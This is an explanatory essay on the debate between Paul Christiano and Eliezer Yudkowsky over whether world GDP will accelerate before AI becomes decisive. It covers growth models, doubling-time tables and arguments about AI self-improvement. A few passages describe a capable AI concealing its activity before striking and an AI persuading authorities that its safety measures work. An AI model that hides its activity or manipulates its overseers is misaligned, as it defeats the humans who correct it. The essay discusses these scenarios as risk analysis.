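# Will the world economy speed up before AI becomes decisive? Paul Christiano's GDP-doubling definition of slow takeoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky's rejection of it

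## What does the four-year-doubling definition say, and what kind of growth does it describe?

AI risk researchers use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. In February 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano published an essay, *Takeoff speeds*, that tied the idea to a quantity economists already measure, world output, which is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. He expected AI to speed up the whole economy for some years before anyone built a superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost every task. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went through the essay passage by passage in September 2021 and rejected most of it. Yudkowsky (2021) expected world output to stay on trend until an AI abruptly ended the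 world. Both men thought AI far more capable than people was coming, but they disagreed about what the economy would look like shortly before it arrived.

### The definition

Christiano predicted a slow takeoff, meaning that "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" would come before "the first 1 year interval in which world output doubles". He added that an eight-year doubling would likewise come before a two-year one, and so on. In a fast takeoff, output doubles within one year before any four-year doubling has finished.

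The word "complete" means that the four years must end before the one year begins. If the two intervals could overlap, every takeoff would count as slow, because output doubles over any four-year window that includes a year in which it doubles. The research group AI Impacts read the definition as ruling out overlap when it looked for historical cases in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020).

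A doubling in n years corresponds to steady yearly growth of 2^(1/n) − 1. That is about 9% a year for a doubling in eight years, 19% for four years, 41% for two years and 100% for one year. The International Monetary Fund forecasts world growth of 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At that rate, output takes about 23 years to double. So even in the "slow" scenario, the world economy grows at about six times its present rate for four years.

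Some futures fit neither label. Matthew Barnett (2020), in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, pointed out that output might never double within a year, and called this "no takeoff". Classifying a catastrophe also depends on how output is measured. Yudkowsky was happy to bet against a prior four-year doubling, provided that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counts as the first one-year doubling. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) instead models his prediction as growth plummeting to zero in 2031. That model contains no one-year doubling, so even a takeoff as abrupt as the one he predicts would not count as fast.

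### The quarrel over the word "slow"

Christiano thought the label "slow takeoff" invited misunderstanding. He wrote that the main disagreement was about the period before superintelligence, so a slow takeoff meant that AI would affect the world more, and sooner. If the last step to superintelligence is gradual, weaker systems must already be changing the world a great deal.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made the same point in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) with a graph in which the "slow" curve is higher than the fast one at every point. Yudkowsky called Christiano's phrasing "disingenuous". He objected that people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect the large effects to come further in the future, and "earlier" only relative to the moment when superintelligence becomes reachable. In his version of the graph, the slow curve starts to climb a little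 before the fast one peaks, and reaches the top later. Christiano and Alexander are right if superintelligence arrives on the same date either way, but Yudkowsky replies that the date itself depends on how intelligence scales, which is part of what they are arguing about.

Raemon (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, made the more practical complaint that newcomers, including policy makers, hear "slow" and assume that powerful AI is a long way off. Raemon weakly expected a gradual takeoff to bring powerful AI sooner, since AI would already be helping to build more AI, and proposed replacing the terms with "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". Christiano's use of "slow" also conflicts with an older one. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) reserved the word for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries, so Bostrom would class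 a transition that takes a few years, as Christiano's might, as "moderate".

### What the test requires of a growth curve

Growth at a fixed percentage is exponential. In symbols, output Y changes at the rate dY/dt = sY, the growth rate s never changes, and every doubling takes as long as the last. An economy like that cannot pass through a four-year doubling on its way to a one-year doubling, because it never changes pace. Christiano's scenario needs growth that accelerates, and the simplest formula for it is hyperbolic:

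dY/dt = sY^(1+b), with b greater than 0.

Now the growth rate is sY^b, which rises as output rises. The solution is

Y = C(T − t)^(−1/b),

where C is a constant and T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity.

Each doubling takes 2^(−b) times as long as the one before, because output doubles whenever the time remaining, T − t, falls to 2^(−b) of what it was. If D years remain when a doubling starts, that doubling takes D(1 − 2^(−b)) years and leaves 2^(−b)D, and the next doubling takes the same fraction of this smaller remainder. The doubling just before the first one-year doubling therefore took 2^b years, and the economy passes the test if that number is four or less. So b can be at most 2, which means that no doubling may take less than a quarter as long as the one before. Christiano's companion clause about eight and two years gives the same limit, since only the ratio between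 the two doubling times matters.

With b = 1 the doublings halve each time:

| Length of doubling | Starts (years before T) | Ends (years before T) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 16 | 8 | 9% |
| 4 years | 8 | 4 | 19% |
| 2 years | 4 | 2 | 41% |
| 1 year | 2 | 1 | 100% |

The four-year doubling ends two years before the one-year doubling starts. That is a pass, though two years is not much of a warning.

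A jump from 3% growth straight to 100% falls far short of the test for slow takeoff, because four years at 3% add less than 13% to output. Less obviously, growth of 5, 10, 20 and 40% in successive years, followed by a year of 100%, also fails, because the first four years multiply output by only 1.94. Most people living through those years would surely say that the economy had sped up before the year of 100% growth, but this would still count as a fast takeoff.

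An economy can meet the definition without output heading for infinity. For example, it could grow 19% a year for four years, double in the fifth and then stop growing. Christiano gave a more realistic case in a reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post about a hypothetical booming AI sector inside an otherwise ordinary economy. Suppose AI can replace human work perfectly, so that total output is AI output plus human output, and suppose AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling then comes when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, taking the total from 2 to 4 times human output. Four years earlier, AI output was close to zero and the total was about 1, so the preceding four years also contain a doubling (just barely, and with some help from ordinary growth in human output). If AI output quadruples every year instead, the one-year doubling starts when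 AI output is only half of human output, and the economy doesn't meet the definition. Tripling is roughly the dividing line, and in that case growth levels off at 200% a year, with no singularity.

### Has the world economy ever grown like this?

It arguably has over thousands of years. David Roodman, an economist then at the funder Open Philanthropy, fitted a hyperbolic-type model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, adds a depreciation term and a random shock at every instant to the equation above, so that a plague or a lucky invention can shift everything that follows. He chose the parameters that made each observation most likely given the one before it. His preferred exponent is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

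That is far below the limit of 2. Each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last, and on a smooth curve of this shape the first four-year doubling would finish about five and a half years before the first one-year doubling began. Christiano's condition would therefore hold comfortably if the long-run pattern resumed.

In the same fit, output reaches infinity in a median year of 2047. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's (2020) plain-language account, gives a 95% range of 16 years either side. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, his colleague Tom Davidson drew a less absurd implication from the model, that world growth has a 50% chance of reaching 30% a year by 2043.

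Roodman argues from standard growth theory that a bigger economy should grow faster because one person's use of an idea does not stop anyone else from using it. Suppose one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology produces one unit of output. Doubling the first three doubles output, as if someone had copied the whole economy. Doubling technology as well quadruples output. If the economy reinvests on the same terms, the inputs next triple, which multiplies output by nine, from 4 to 36. Textbook models instead get steady growth by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate whatever the economy does.

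Roodman does not believe output will become infinite. His model leaves out the time new ideas take to spread, the depletion of natural resources, and the ways people change their behaviour when circumstances change. When he added a resource that economic activity depletes, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He takes this as a sign that the human economy is unstable over the long run, and he considers AI the most likely cause of another acceleration. Acceleration also does not have to end in a singularity. Roodman describes a 1988 model by the demographer Ronald Lee in which growth can keep speeding up forever while output stays finite at every date. An economy whose growth rate rises exponentially passes Christiano's test as long as that rate increases by less than about 93% a year.

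The median date also moves between 2041 and 2060 depending on whether the series starts a million years ago or in 10,000 BC, and on whether it includes every year since 1950 or one per decade. The model's poor fit to recent history is a bigger problem. Growth in the nineteenth century ran well above what the model predicts from earlier data, and growth since 1960 has run below it. A smooth hyperbola with Roodman's exponent and an infinity in 2047 implies that the world economy would be growing at about 9% a year by now, three times the actual rate. In an older forecast of this type, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population in 1960 and, apparently tongue in cheek, dated its infinity to Friday 13 November 2026, but population growth peaked in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote.

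Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubted that there was a long hyperbolic trend. He agreed that growth clearly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but argued that a single step up explains the evidence at least as well and that most figures for earlier periods are close to guesswork. As far as he could tell, the widely used population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC go back to one speculative paragraph in an old book. Christiano agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too noisy to show acceleration. But he argued that growth has plainly accelerated since 1500, when the records are better, and that a few separate exponential phases fit that period terribly. Roodman objected, in a comment on Garfinkel's essay, that Garfinkel mostly tested whether b equals 1, when any b above 0 produces acceleration and a singularity. I think Garfinkel's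 point about the data holds despite both replies. The case for a hyperbola rests mainly on the last five centuries, and the most recent decades fit it poorly.

### Precedents for a fast takeoff

AI Impacts asked whether output has ever doubled in n years without first having doubled in 4n years or less, a narrower question that needs no model. The group took a series of world output estimates from Wikipedia, most of them by the economist J. Bradford DeLong, and checked each date. Two cases stood out. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, and had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, with no record of an earlier doubling that took 24,000 years or less. The three centuries after 1300 came close to qualifying, but output had already doubled in the 1,200 years up to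 1200.

The evidence for these precedents is thin. AI Impacts called the records behind the older case fairly sparse, and in May 2020 it added a note to its own spreadsheet saying the spreadsheet was temporarily wrong. DeLong's series draws on the ancient population figures that Garfinkel traced to a single paragraph. For incomes before 1820, DeLong extrapolated from the relationship between income and population growth in much later times, a step that Roodman rejected.

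Christiano had described his threshold as one that would break any plausible historical precedent. When a critic pointed to the AI Impacts result, he conceded that this was wrong and rewrote the sentence. The new version said that he had meant the threshold to be faster than anything in history, but that a takeoff that crossed it would probably resemble the agricultural revolution sped up ten thousand times. He still suspected that better data would show that those ancient accelerations were less abrupt.

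## Why did Christiano expect the economy to accelerate first, and how sure was he?

Christiano expected the economy to accelerate first, and he reasoned more from how people develop technology than from fitted curves. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) starts from the claim that making a slightly worse version of something is usually easier than making the thing itself. If many people are trying, somebody will get the worse version working first.

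### A slightly worse AI comes first

Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, and that this earlier AI would already transform the world, bringing almost as much growth and military power as its successor. People would expect this and invest heavily in it, so nobody would stumble on powerful AI while working on something else. The economy would therefore speed up in stages. Christiano gave the example of a merely "very powerful" AI that brings growth of perhaps 50% a year, and he expected it to take years to get from there to 100%.

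Christiano's step about investors starts from a company that can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. He thought it would then almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much six months earlier, for an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, because that investor would collect six months of enormous profits. By the same reasoning, that project should have had its own predecessor, a year before the final one and at a quarter of its price. If an AI that could take over the world appeared without such predecessors, many investors must have missed the chance to make large profits.

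Christiano did expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI in a feedback loop, followed by runaway growth. He argued only that AI that is mediocre at improving itself would come before AI that is great at it. He answered other arguments for a sudden jump similarly. One was that companies are slow to deploy today's AI but would be quick to deploy a very powerful one. He expected there to be systems in between that take an intermediate time to deploy. Chimpanzees were a harder case for him, since their brains are so like ours but they have so little effect on the world. He replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI developers will be selecting for usefulness all along.

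Chess engines, computers and ships all improved gradually, which offers historical support for the argument. Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, lists these examples but warns that each side can pick analogies to suit itself, and Yudkowsky can cite the atomic bomb and the Wright brothers as counterexamples. The first step of Christiano's argument is hard to deny. His conclusion depends mostly on the second step, that a slightly worse AI has nearly as much impact, and this is the step Yudkowsky disputes most strongly.

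Even if every step of Christiano's argument is right, it establishes only the order of events. The slightly worse AI could arrive four years or four weeks before the better one, and whether takeoff is slow by his definition depends on the length of that gap.

### How fast is AI when it overtakes its makers?

In the 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano described AI systems gradually becoming more useful in any given field until their output is comparable to that of the people working in it. He estimated that AI would then take about a year, "rather than weeks", to become twice as impactful.

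On this reasoning, AI will contribute a little to AI research at first, then more, and will overtake human researchers when it improves AI about as fast as they do. An AI that can double its abilities in ten seconds cannot be the first to overtake them, because an earlier AI that needed a year would already have done so. Christiano compared this to human culture, which overtook biological evolution when the two were about equally fast.

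Progress speeds up after the crossover. Christiano imagined AI making all of AI research twice as fast, then twice as fast again after six months, and again after another three. Doublings of 12, 6 and 3 months, and so on, add up to no more than two years. So unless the economy lags far behind AI research, most of a four-year doubling of world output has to happen before AI overtakes the researchers. The crossover argument makes an explosion within weeks less likely, but it does not imply a slow takeoff without the earlier claim that weaker AI is already very valuable.

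Christiano also said he would expect a sudden takeoff in some circumstances, such as if people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. He thought large jumps were easier in fields where few people had spent much. He estimated research spending in 2021 at roughly $10 billion a year for AI and $100 billion for hardware, and expected something more like trillions by the time AI became dangerous, which would leave few easy gains for a newcomer. If total spending to date instead rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year, his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's. He also said he would have little confidence in his prediction if an AI was already building on the scale of a Dyson sphere, a structure enclosing a star, in 2025.

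### Adding AI output to human output

Michael Dickens objected in February 2023, in *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, that a powerful technology can grow for years without showing up in GDP. He sketched an AI sector that grows quickly but stays too small to affect total GDP until shortly before it becomes transformative. Christiano replied with his simple model of human output plus AI output, in which the line between slow and fast takeoff falls where AI output roughly triples each year.

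The line comes from a little algebra. Hold human output at 1 and let AI output, A, multiply by g every year. World output doubles over the coming year if

1 + gA = 2(1 + A),

so the first one-year doubling starts when A = 1/(g − 2). The takeoff counts as slow if output at that moment, 1 + A, is at least twice what it was four years earlier, 1 + A/g⁴.

| AI output multiplies each year by | AI output when the one-year doubling starts | World growth in each of the four years before | Total growth over those four years | Takeoff |
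|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 7%, 17%, 36%, 67% | 2.85-fold | Slow |
| 3 | 1 | 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% | 1.98-fold | Borderline |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1%, 2%, 9%, 33% | 1.50-fold | Fast |

If human output is flat, the exact boundary is just under 3. If human output grows by 3% a year, the boundary rises to about 3.2, because ordinary growth helps the economy complete its four-year doubling. If AI output doubles each year or grows more slowly, the world economy never doubles within a year.

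The borderline case is more abrupt than the takeoff Christiano described in 2018. Growth is still 2% at first, then reaches 50% three years later and 100% the year after that. Dickens was therefore right that a takeoff can look sudden in GDP even when AI output grows at a steady rate, and Christiano that such a takeoff can still meet the definition or narrowly miss it.

### What would slow the takeoff down or speed it up

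When he wrote his reply, Christiano believed that AI output was more than tripling each year, which points to a fast takeoff in the simple model. But he expected the real takeoff to be significantly slower because of several factors the model omits.

Christiano gave most weight to complementarity, meaning that people and AI produce more together than they would in total separately. For example, an AI might handle hour-long jobs well but month-long projects badly, so a person who plans the month and gives the AI hour-long jobs gets more done than the two would working apart. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that this difference in task length would by itself make the takeoff unambiguously slow.

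A standard economic formula for partial substitutes shows how much this could matter. Let world output be (√H + √A)², where H and A are what humans and AI would produce alone. When each would produce 1 alone, together they produce 4. Under this formula, the dividing line between slow and fast takeoff moves from an AI sector that grows 3-fold each year to one that grows about 5.6-fold. An AI sector that quadruples every year, a clear case of fast takeoff in the table, would then produce a slow takeoff. The formula assumes a generous amount of complementarity, but a smaller amount would still move the line.

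A commenter on the same post disagreed, citing Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the parts of a process nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. The commenter argued that people hold AI back if they remain in the process, and that the large gains come only when they leave it entirely. If persuaded otherwise on this point, the commenter would have thought slow takeoff likely. Christiano saw some merit in the idea that full automation has big advantages, but he thought some complementarity between people and AI would clearly remain, and noted that in 2023 it was massive.

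Capital also limits how fast AI can improve. Research needs new computers and large experiments as well as labour, so doubling the number of researchers, human or artificial, does not double the results. Researchers also duplicate each other's work. Christiano did not think any one of these effects would be enough for a slow takeoff, but each means that a fast takeoff requires a higher rate of AI progress. Investment might slow as well. Rising spending was driving part of the growth in AI, and companies that already spend tens or hundreds of billions of dollars cannot keep multiplying that amount as easily.

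On the other hand, AI labour may go mostly into AI research. Few people work in that field, and Christiano thought it quite plausible that the equivalent of only a few million would be working on AI when it became transformative. If half of all AI output went back into AI research, progress would start to accelerate once AI could do the work of millions of people, long before it could do the work of billions and while it was still a tiny part of the economy. If AI output then began to multiply tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling in the simple model would start when AI output was an eighth of human output, and world output would have grown by only about an eighth in the preceding four years.

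In 2023 the economic return on running more AI systems was very small, but Christiano expected it eventually to be at least as high as the return on adding human workers. As it rose, the value of AI output could accelerate even if the number and quality of AI systems grew at a steady rate, and the higher returns would attract more investment.

These effects make the result depend on how one values AI research. Christiano thought some reasonable measures of output would probably show a fast takeoff and others a slow one. He considered a fast takeoff fairly unlikely on the measure most favourable to him, in which imaginary "alien accountants" value everything on Earth by its long-term worth. That is a weak defence of a prediction about world output, because the main attraction of using world output was that statisticians already measure it. If official GDP doubles in one year before it has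 completed a doubling in four years, most people would reasonably say he was wrong.

### From 30% to nearly even odds

Christiano at first put the chance of a fast rather than slow takeoff, by his own definition, at about 30%. Alexander reported the figure as about a third in 2022. In his 2023 reply to Dickens, Christiano raised it to 40–50%.

Christiano said that almost all of the probability now lay in cases quite close to the boundary, so this was a smaller step towards Yudkowsky than it looks. In the table, a case can fail because the economy grows 1.98-fold in four years instead of twofold, a difference that nobody living through those years would notice. Over the same period, his probability for the abrupt scenarios he called "teleportation", in which a powerful technology appears almost from nowhere, continued to fall, to below 10%, depending on how one defined them. He had also told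 Yudkowsky in 2021 that world growth of 10% in a single year was very likely before any catastrophe. By 2023 he was close to undecided about the four-year test, but he still disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether AI would visibly change the economy first.

### How large does AI revenue get?

Christiano thought the biggest question was how much revenue general AI would earn before it became transformative. In the 2023 exchange he guessed that this revenue was then in the billions of dollars and growing two- to fourfold a year. He thought a slow takeoff was very likely if revenue reached tens of trillions by that point. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, whether takeoff was slow would depend strongly on how one valued speculative investments in AI.

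Christiano found it easy to imagine AI revenue reaching trillions of dollars. He wrote that one could get there by listing enough uses for AI, or by extending the growth rates of the time for another five to ten years. For instance, revenue that started at $3 billion and tripled every year would pass $700 billion after five years and reach about $20 trillion after eight. A shorter timeline to transformative AI would leave less time for this growth. Christiano thought transformative AI was most likely to come in the 2030s, and suggested that people who found a slow takeoff hard to picture were mainly those who could not imagine transformative AI arriving later than the 2020s.

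Anyone can follow the revenue test while world GDP is still on trend, but a high figure alone would not quite settle the question. Suppose human output is worth $100 trillion a year and AI output quadruples annually. In the simple model, AI is already producing $50 trillion a year when the first one-year doubling starts, and the takeoff still counts as fast. Tens of trillions in revenue would favour Christiano's view only if AI took long enough to reach that level, or if complementarity and scarce capital slowed the last part of its growth, as he expected.

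## Why does Yudkowsky expect GDP to stay on trend until AI is decisive?

In 2021, Yudkowsky mainly expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until, within three seconds, "everybody falls over dead". The quote is from his commentary on Christiano's essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). (Yudkowsky gave the 5% from memory, and Christiano put the real rate at 3–4%.) Christiano had described a fast takeoff as growth that goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky rejected that description too, because he expected that growth would never reach 3,000%. This is why he set the condition that the consumption of the solar system must count as the one-year doubling.

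Some of Yudkowsky's arguments, such as those about regulation and slow adoption, are about GDP and would apply even if AI improved as smoothly as Christiano expects. In others, he argues that AI itself will go abruptly from harmless to decisive. Alexander makes a similar distinction in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* between what he calls Yudkowsky's contingent and fundamental disagreements with Christiano. If the GDP arguments are right, Yudkowsky could be wrong about how abruptly AI will improve and still be right that world output won't speed up before AI becomes decisive.

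### Why GDP might not respond

Yudkowsky counts world GDP among the smoothest series he knows. It adds up more small things than almost any other statistic, and most products pass through a chain of stages, so when one stage speeds up, the others still hold back the total. He gave these reasons in a follow-up discussion that Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky held the next week. (Ajeya Cotra was then forecasting AI progress at Open Philanthropy.)

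Yudkowsky thinks the stages that AI can't speed up are mostly bureaucratic. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, but then they have to wait for permission. If permission takes a year, an AI that designs the vaccine in an hour shortens the whole process by less than 0.3%. Governments could also raise world output a great deal by opening their borders and letting people build houses. They choose not to, so he expects them to stop AI from building houses too. A self-driving car that can handle 99% of road situations is almost worthless on existing roads. It would be very useful in a new city that admitted no other cars, but he thought nobody could build such a city any more.

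These obstacles are political, and Yudkowsky could imagine a world without them in which GDP doubles before AI becomes decisive. He described how fairly crude AI could bring this about by persuading voters on Twitter to accept open borders and new housing, but he said everyone would still die afterwards.

Christiano expected growth to start in factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and everything else that goes into a data centre, so he thought housing and healthcare were the wrong industries to look at. Some governments might refuse to build these things, but he thought it improbable that all would. Cotra added that much of this work involves little regulation and no contact with customers, and that Google was already using machine learning to share out work among its AI chips. Yudkowsky replied that rich countries do all make the same mistakes, as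 with borders, and that sharing out work among chips soon stops yielding gains. He also doubted that even ten times as many programmers would raise world GDP much, though he was less sure of that.

Christiano's list answers the claim that regulation blocks everything well, but it doesn't get the world to a four-year doubling of output. He guessed that when AI takes over the work of improving AI, the hardware and software industries, including research, will make up 10–20% of GDP (his imaginary alien accountants would value them at 80% or more). A sector that grows from almost nothing to 20% of output raises the total by only a quarter. The rest of the doubling would have to come from other industries, or from the time after AI takes over. In Yudkowsky's example, quadrupling the production of computing capacity from 2.5% of world GDP could be an important part of an intelligence explosion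 but would add less than a tenth to output.

GDP could also stay on trend because a capable AI is hiding. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to conceal 95% of what it is doing has good reason to do nothing suspicious, and that one able to conceal everything has good reason to strike. Developers might also hold back if their AI was powerful enough to attract unwelcome attention but not to save the world. These reasons could explain why the last and strongest systems wouldn't show up in GDP, but not why weaker systems, which have nothing to hide, would earn so little.

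### Most of the technology, little of the impact

Yudkowsky's arguments about AI start by disputing Christiano's claim that a slightly worse AI would have nearly as much impact. He replied that an AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not be 95% as capable, and that an AI that is 95% as capable need not have even 10% of the effect. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. The prototypes that the Wright brothers built before the Flyer were not just slightly slower aircraft. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have, but nowhere near 10% of the impact.

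Christiano answers that AI developers select for usefulness, whereas evolution did not. Alexander illustrates this with an imaginary company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales jump when somebody notices, but a company that cared about profit wouldn't have left the gap for years.

Yudkowsky granted that selecting for usefulness should change the shape of the curve, but not that it would make the curve smooth. Evolution selected early humans for chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brains could also build nuclear plants. Because evolution adds only a few genes at a time, he inferred that a small change to a chimpanzee-like design can produce a huge range of abilities at once. AI developers could find a similar change before less general AI has had time to transform the economy.

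They also disagreed about what had changed. Christiano thought it was mainly brain size, along with other changes of a kind already under way in primates. Yudkowsky objected that if size were enough, elephants, whose brains weigh three to four times as much as ours, or large dinosaurs should have reached human-level intelligence first. Christiano answered that elephants need big brains to control big bodies. He also denied that every good trait available to a species evolves, since birds are clever with small brains that use little energy, and primates never evolved brains that efficient.

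The timing of human evolution is awkward for Christiano whoever is right about brain size. Alexander notes that the step from chimpanzee to human took about seven million of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period. The same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is about one year, which is too short for a four-year doubling. Alexander calls this comparison forced, and Christiano persuaded him not to put much weight on chimpanzees. That seems right, because one case under a very different kind of selection shows that a jump can happen but is weak evidence of how likely one is.

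### The nuclear pile

Christiano argued that mediocre self-improvement would come first. Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops don't work that way, and gave the example of the nuclear pile, an early form of reactor. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new splits each split causes. After n generations, the rate of splitting is kⁿ times the starting rate.

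| Multiplication factor | Rate after 1,000 generations | Rate after 10,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.37 times the starting rate | 0.00005 times |
| 1.001 | 2.7 times | 22,000 times |

The factors differ by only 0.2%, but the reaction dies out in one pile and keeps growing in the other. For AI, k would be the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. If k rises smoothly from just below 1 to just above it, self-improvement stops dying out and starts to sustain itself.

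The same arithmetic also gives Christiano some support, because growth just above the threshold is slow. When k is 1.001, the rate takes 693 generations to double. In a nuclear pile, that takes very little time because each generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second. If each generation of AI improvements took a day, doubling would take nearly two years. So crossing the threshold makes an explosion possible, but the explosion is quick only if k rises well above 1 or the generations are very short.

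Yudkowsky expected AI to improve itself quickly. Humans went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI in about 10,000 years, which is a very short time for evolution. He thought the equivalent period for AI would be a month, or possibly an hour.

Christiano replied that if one system can explode in a day, then years earlier there would have been a system that could explode in a month. In the follow-up discussion, he suggested plotting the time each AI would need to explode without human help, and guessed that this time halves every year. At that rate, the time would fall from a month to a day in about five years.

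His guess also implies that if developers start as soon as they can, the first explosion to finish would take about 17 months. An AI that needed ten years would be overtaken by better systems built in the meantime, and anyone who waited for an AI that needed only a day would start too late to finish first. For a two-hour explosion to finish first, the time needed would have to be halving about every 83 minutes, or else fall from "never" to a couple of hours in a single step.

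Yudkowsky expects something like that single step. Cotra suggested that both men think the time needed is infinite for early systems and becomes finite at some threshold. On her reading, Yudkowsky expects the time to be short once it becomes finite, while Christiano expects it to be long at first and then keep falling. Christiano agreed that this was probably their main disagreement.

Alexander found the analogy confusing because he saw nothing in AI that corresponds to the loss of neutrons. Diminishing returns could correspond to it, if each improvement made the next one harder to find. Alexander's better objection is that coding assistants already speed up AI research a little, so Yudkowsky has to suppose a long gap in which better AI brings almost no further benefit, followed by superintelligence. Alexander saw no particular evidence for such a gap. He pointed out that interns in some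 laboratories do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for the rest, so an AI could presumably do two-thirds of the research but not all of it.

### A prototype off the main line

Yudkowsky also thought that the trillions of dollars Christiano expected people to invest in AI might go to projects other than the decisive one. The Wright brothers accounted for very little of the world's spending on vehicles, and the first atomic pile for very little of its spending on weapons. Many companies were investing in better software when the AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, but no other team of that size was attempting the same thing. The decisive AI could likewise be an odd prototype built outside the trillion-dollar mainstream of the industry.

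Yudkowsky thought Christiano was assuming a world without secrets, in which nobody can spend $1 billion on the right approach before somebody else has spent $100 million on it. In such a world, he wrote, factories for mRNA vaccines would have been ready before Covid. He had also read about the troubles at Evergrande, a Chinese property developer, several weeks before related markets fell sharply. If traders could be that slow to react, he saw no reason to count on AI investors to act early.

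Christiano answered that the Wright Flyer mattered little until people had made it much better, and that by then aviation was becoming an industry. He agreed that nuclear weapons were the most extreme case in the history of technology, but still thought they were far less abrupt than what Yudkowsky expected from AI. The Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country responsible for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions.

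He partly conceded the point about Go. He first estimated that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, was about five years ahead of the earlier trend, then recalculated and said ten. He explained that hardly anyone had invested in Go before DeepMind did, so a large laboratory could leap ahead of work by individual programmers. He expected such leaps to become rarer as AI attracted more money.

Christiano also argued that if a world-ending AI could come from nowhere, products earning $100 billion a year sometimes should too. Yudkowsky could answer that regulation and general sluggishness keep such products off the market, and that the decisive AI is special because it is the first to cross a threshold. Christiano called these models "bonkers", but he also noticed that they left the two of them few differing predictions to test in advance. This is a weakness in Yudkowsky's position, because each of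 his arguments about GDP explains why evidence against his arguments about AI might not appear.

### Four years without anything stronger

Yudkowsky's last argument depends on how long the test lasts. For world output to double over four years before AI becomes decisive, he argues, somebody must build an AI general enough to transform the economy but not general enough to improve itself dangerously. Businesses and governments must adopt it immediately. Then, for all four years, nobody can use it, or anything else, to build a more general AI. He asked what sort of AI this could be, and why no rival would build a better one in the meantime.

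In Christiano's picture, the growth comes from a series of AI systems, each somewhat better than the last, rather than from one system that goes unimproved for four years. But none of them can become decisive before the four years are over, so Yudkowsky's question still applies to the series. The argument is about GDP as well as AI, because the more slowly the economy adopts AI, the later a decisive system must arrive for the definition to be met.

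Christiano described one version of a fast takeoff that he found coherent, though unlikely. In this scenario, human researchers double the output of AI once a year for several years, with almost no effect on the physical economy. AI then takes over the research, and the next doublings take six months, three months and so on. These doublings take about a year in total, which is too short for factories and power stations to catch up, so the physical economy changes only after the explosion in software. GDP would stay on trend until then, as Yudkowsky predicts, even though AI improved without any sudden jump.

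### Kokotajlo's point of no return

In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued against using GDP to measure takeoff, and his argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in AI either. He thought people should care about the point of no return, his term for when they can no longer much affect how AI turns out. AI would cause both this moment and faster growth, but perhaps through different abilities and after different delays, so anyone who expects the two to coincide has to explain why. Kokotajlo thought the point of no return could come years before or after growth picked up, and later said it would probably come first.

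He offered a range of scenarios:

- An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could be the power behind a political faction, but it is far too expensive to replace ordinary workers.
- New products need factories, which take years to build, while wars and political struggles can be over sooner. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.
- An AI may not need to conquer anything. It could simply help to persuade the authorities that its safety measures work and that the critics are paranoid.
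- Rival superpowers could keep their best AI for themselves, so that it never reaches the market.
- AI tools for persuasion could damage public reasoning so badly that nobody can solve the remaining problems.

He also showed how the four-year test could mislead. If companies take years to deploy each new technology, the public could see impressive AI everywhere and be alarmed by it, yet world growth could still jump from 3% to 300%, a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. Or a government could build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought and quickly outmanoeuvres everyone who might restrain it. High costs and other bottlenecks could then hold growth down enough for a four-year doubling to come first. The takeoff would count as slow, even though people had lost control before growth accelerated.

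A commenter added that new technologies can even reduce growth at first. According to the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, steam engines, electric dynamos and computers all required costly reorganisation before they brought gains.

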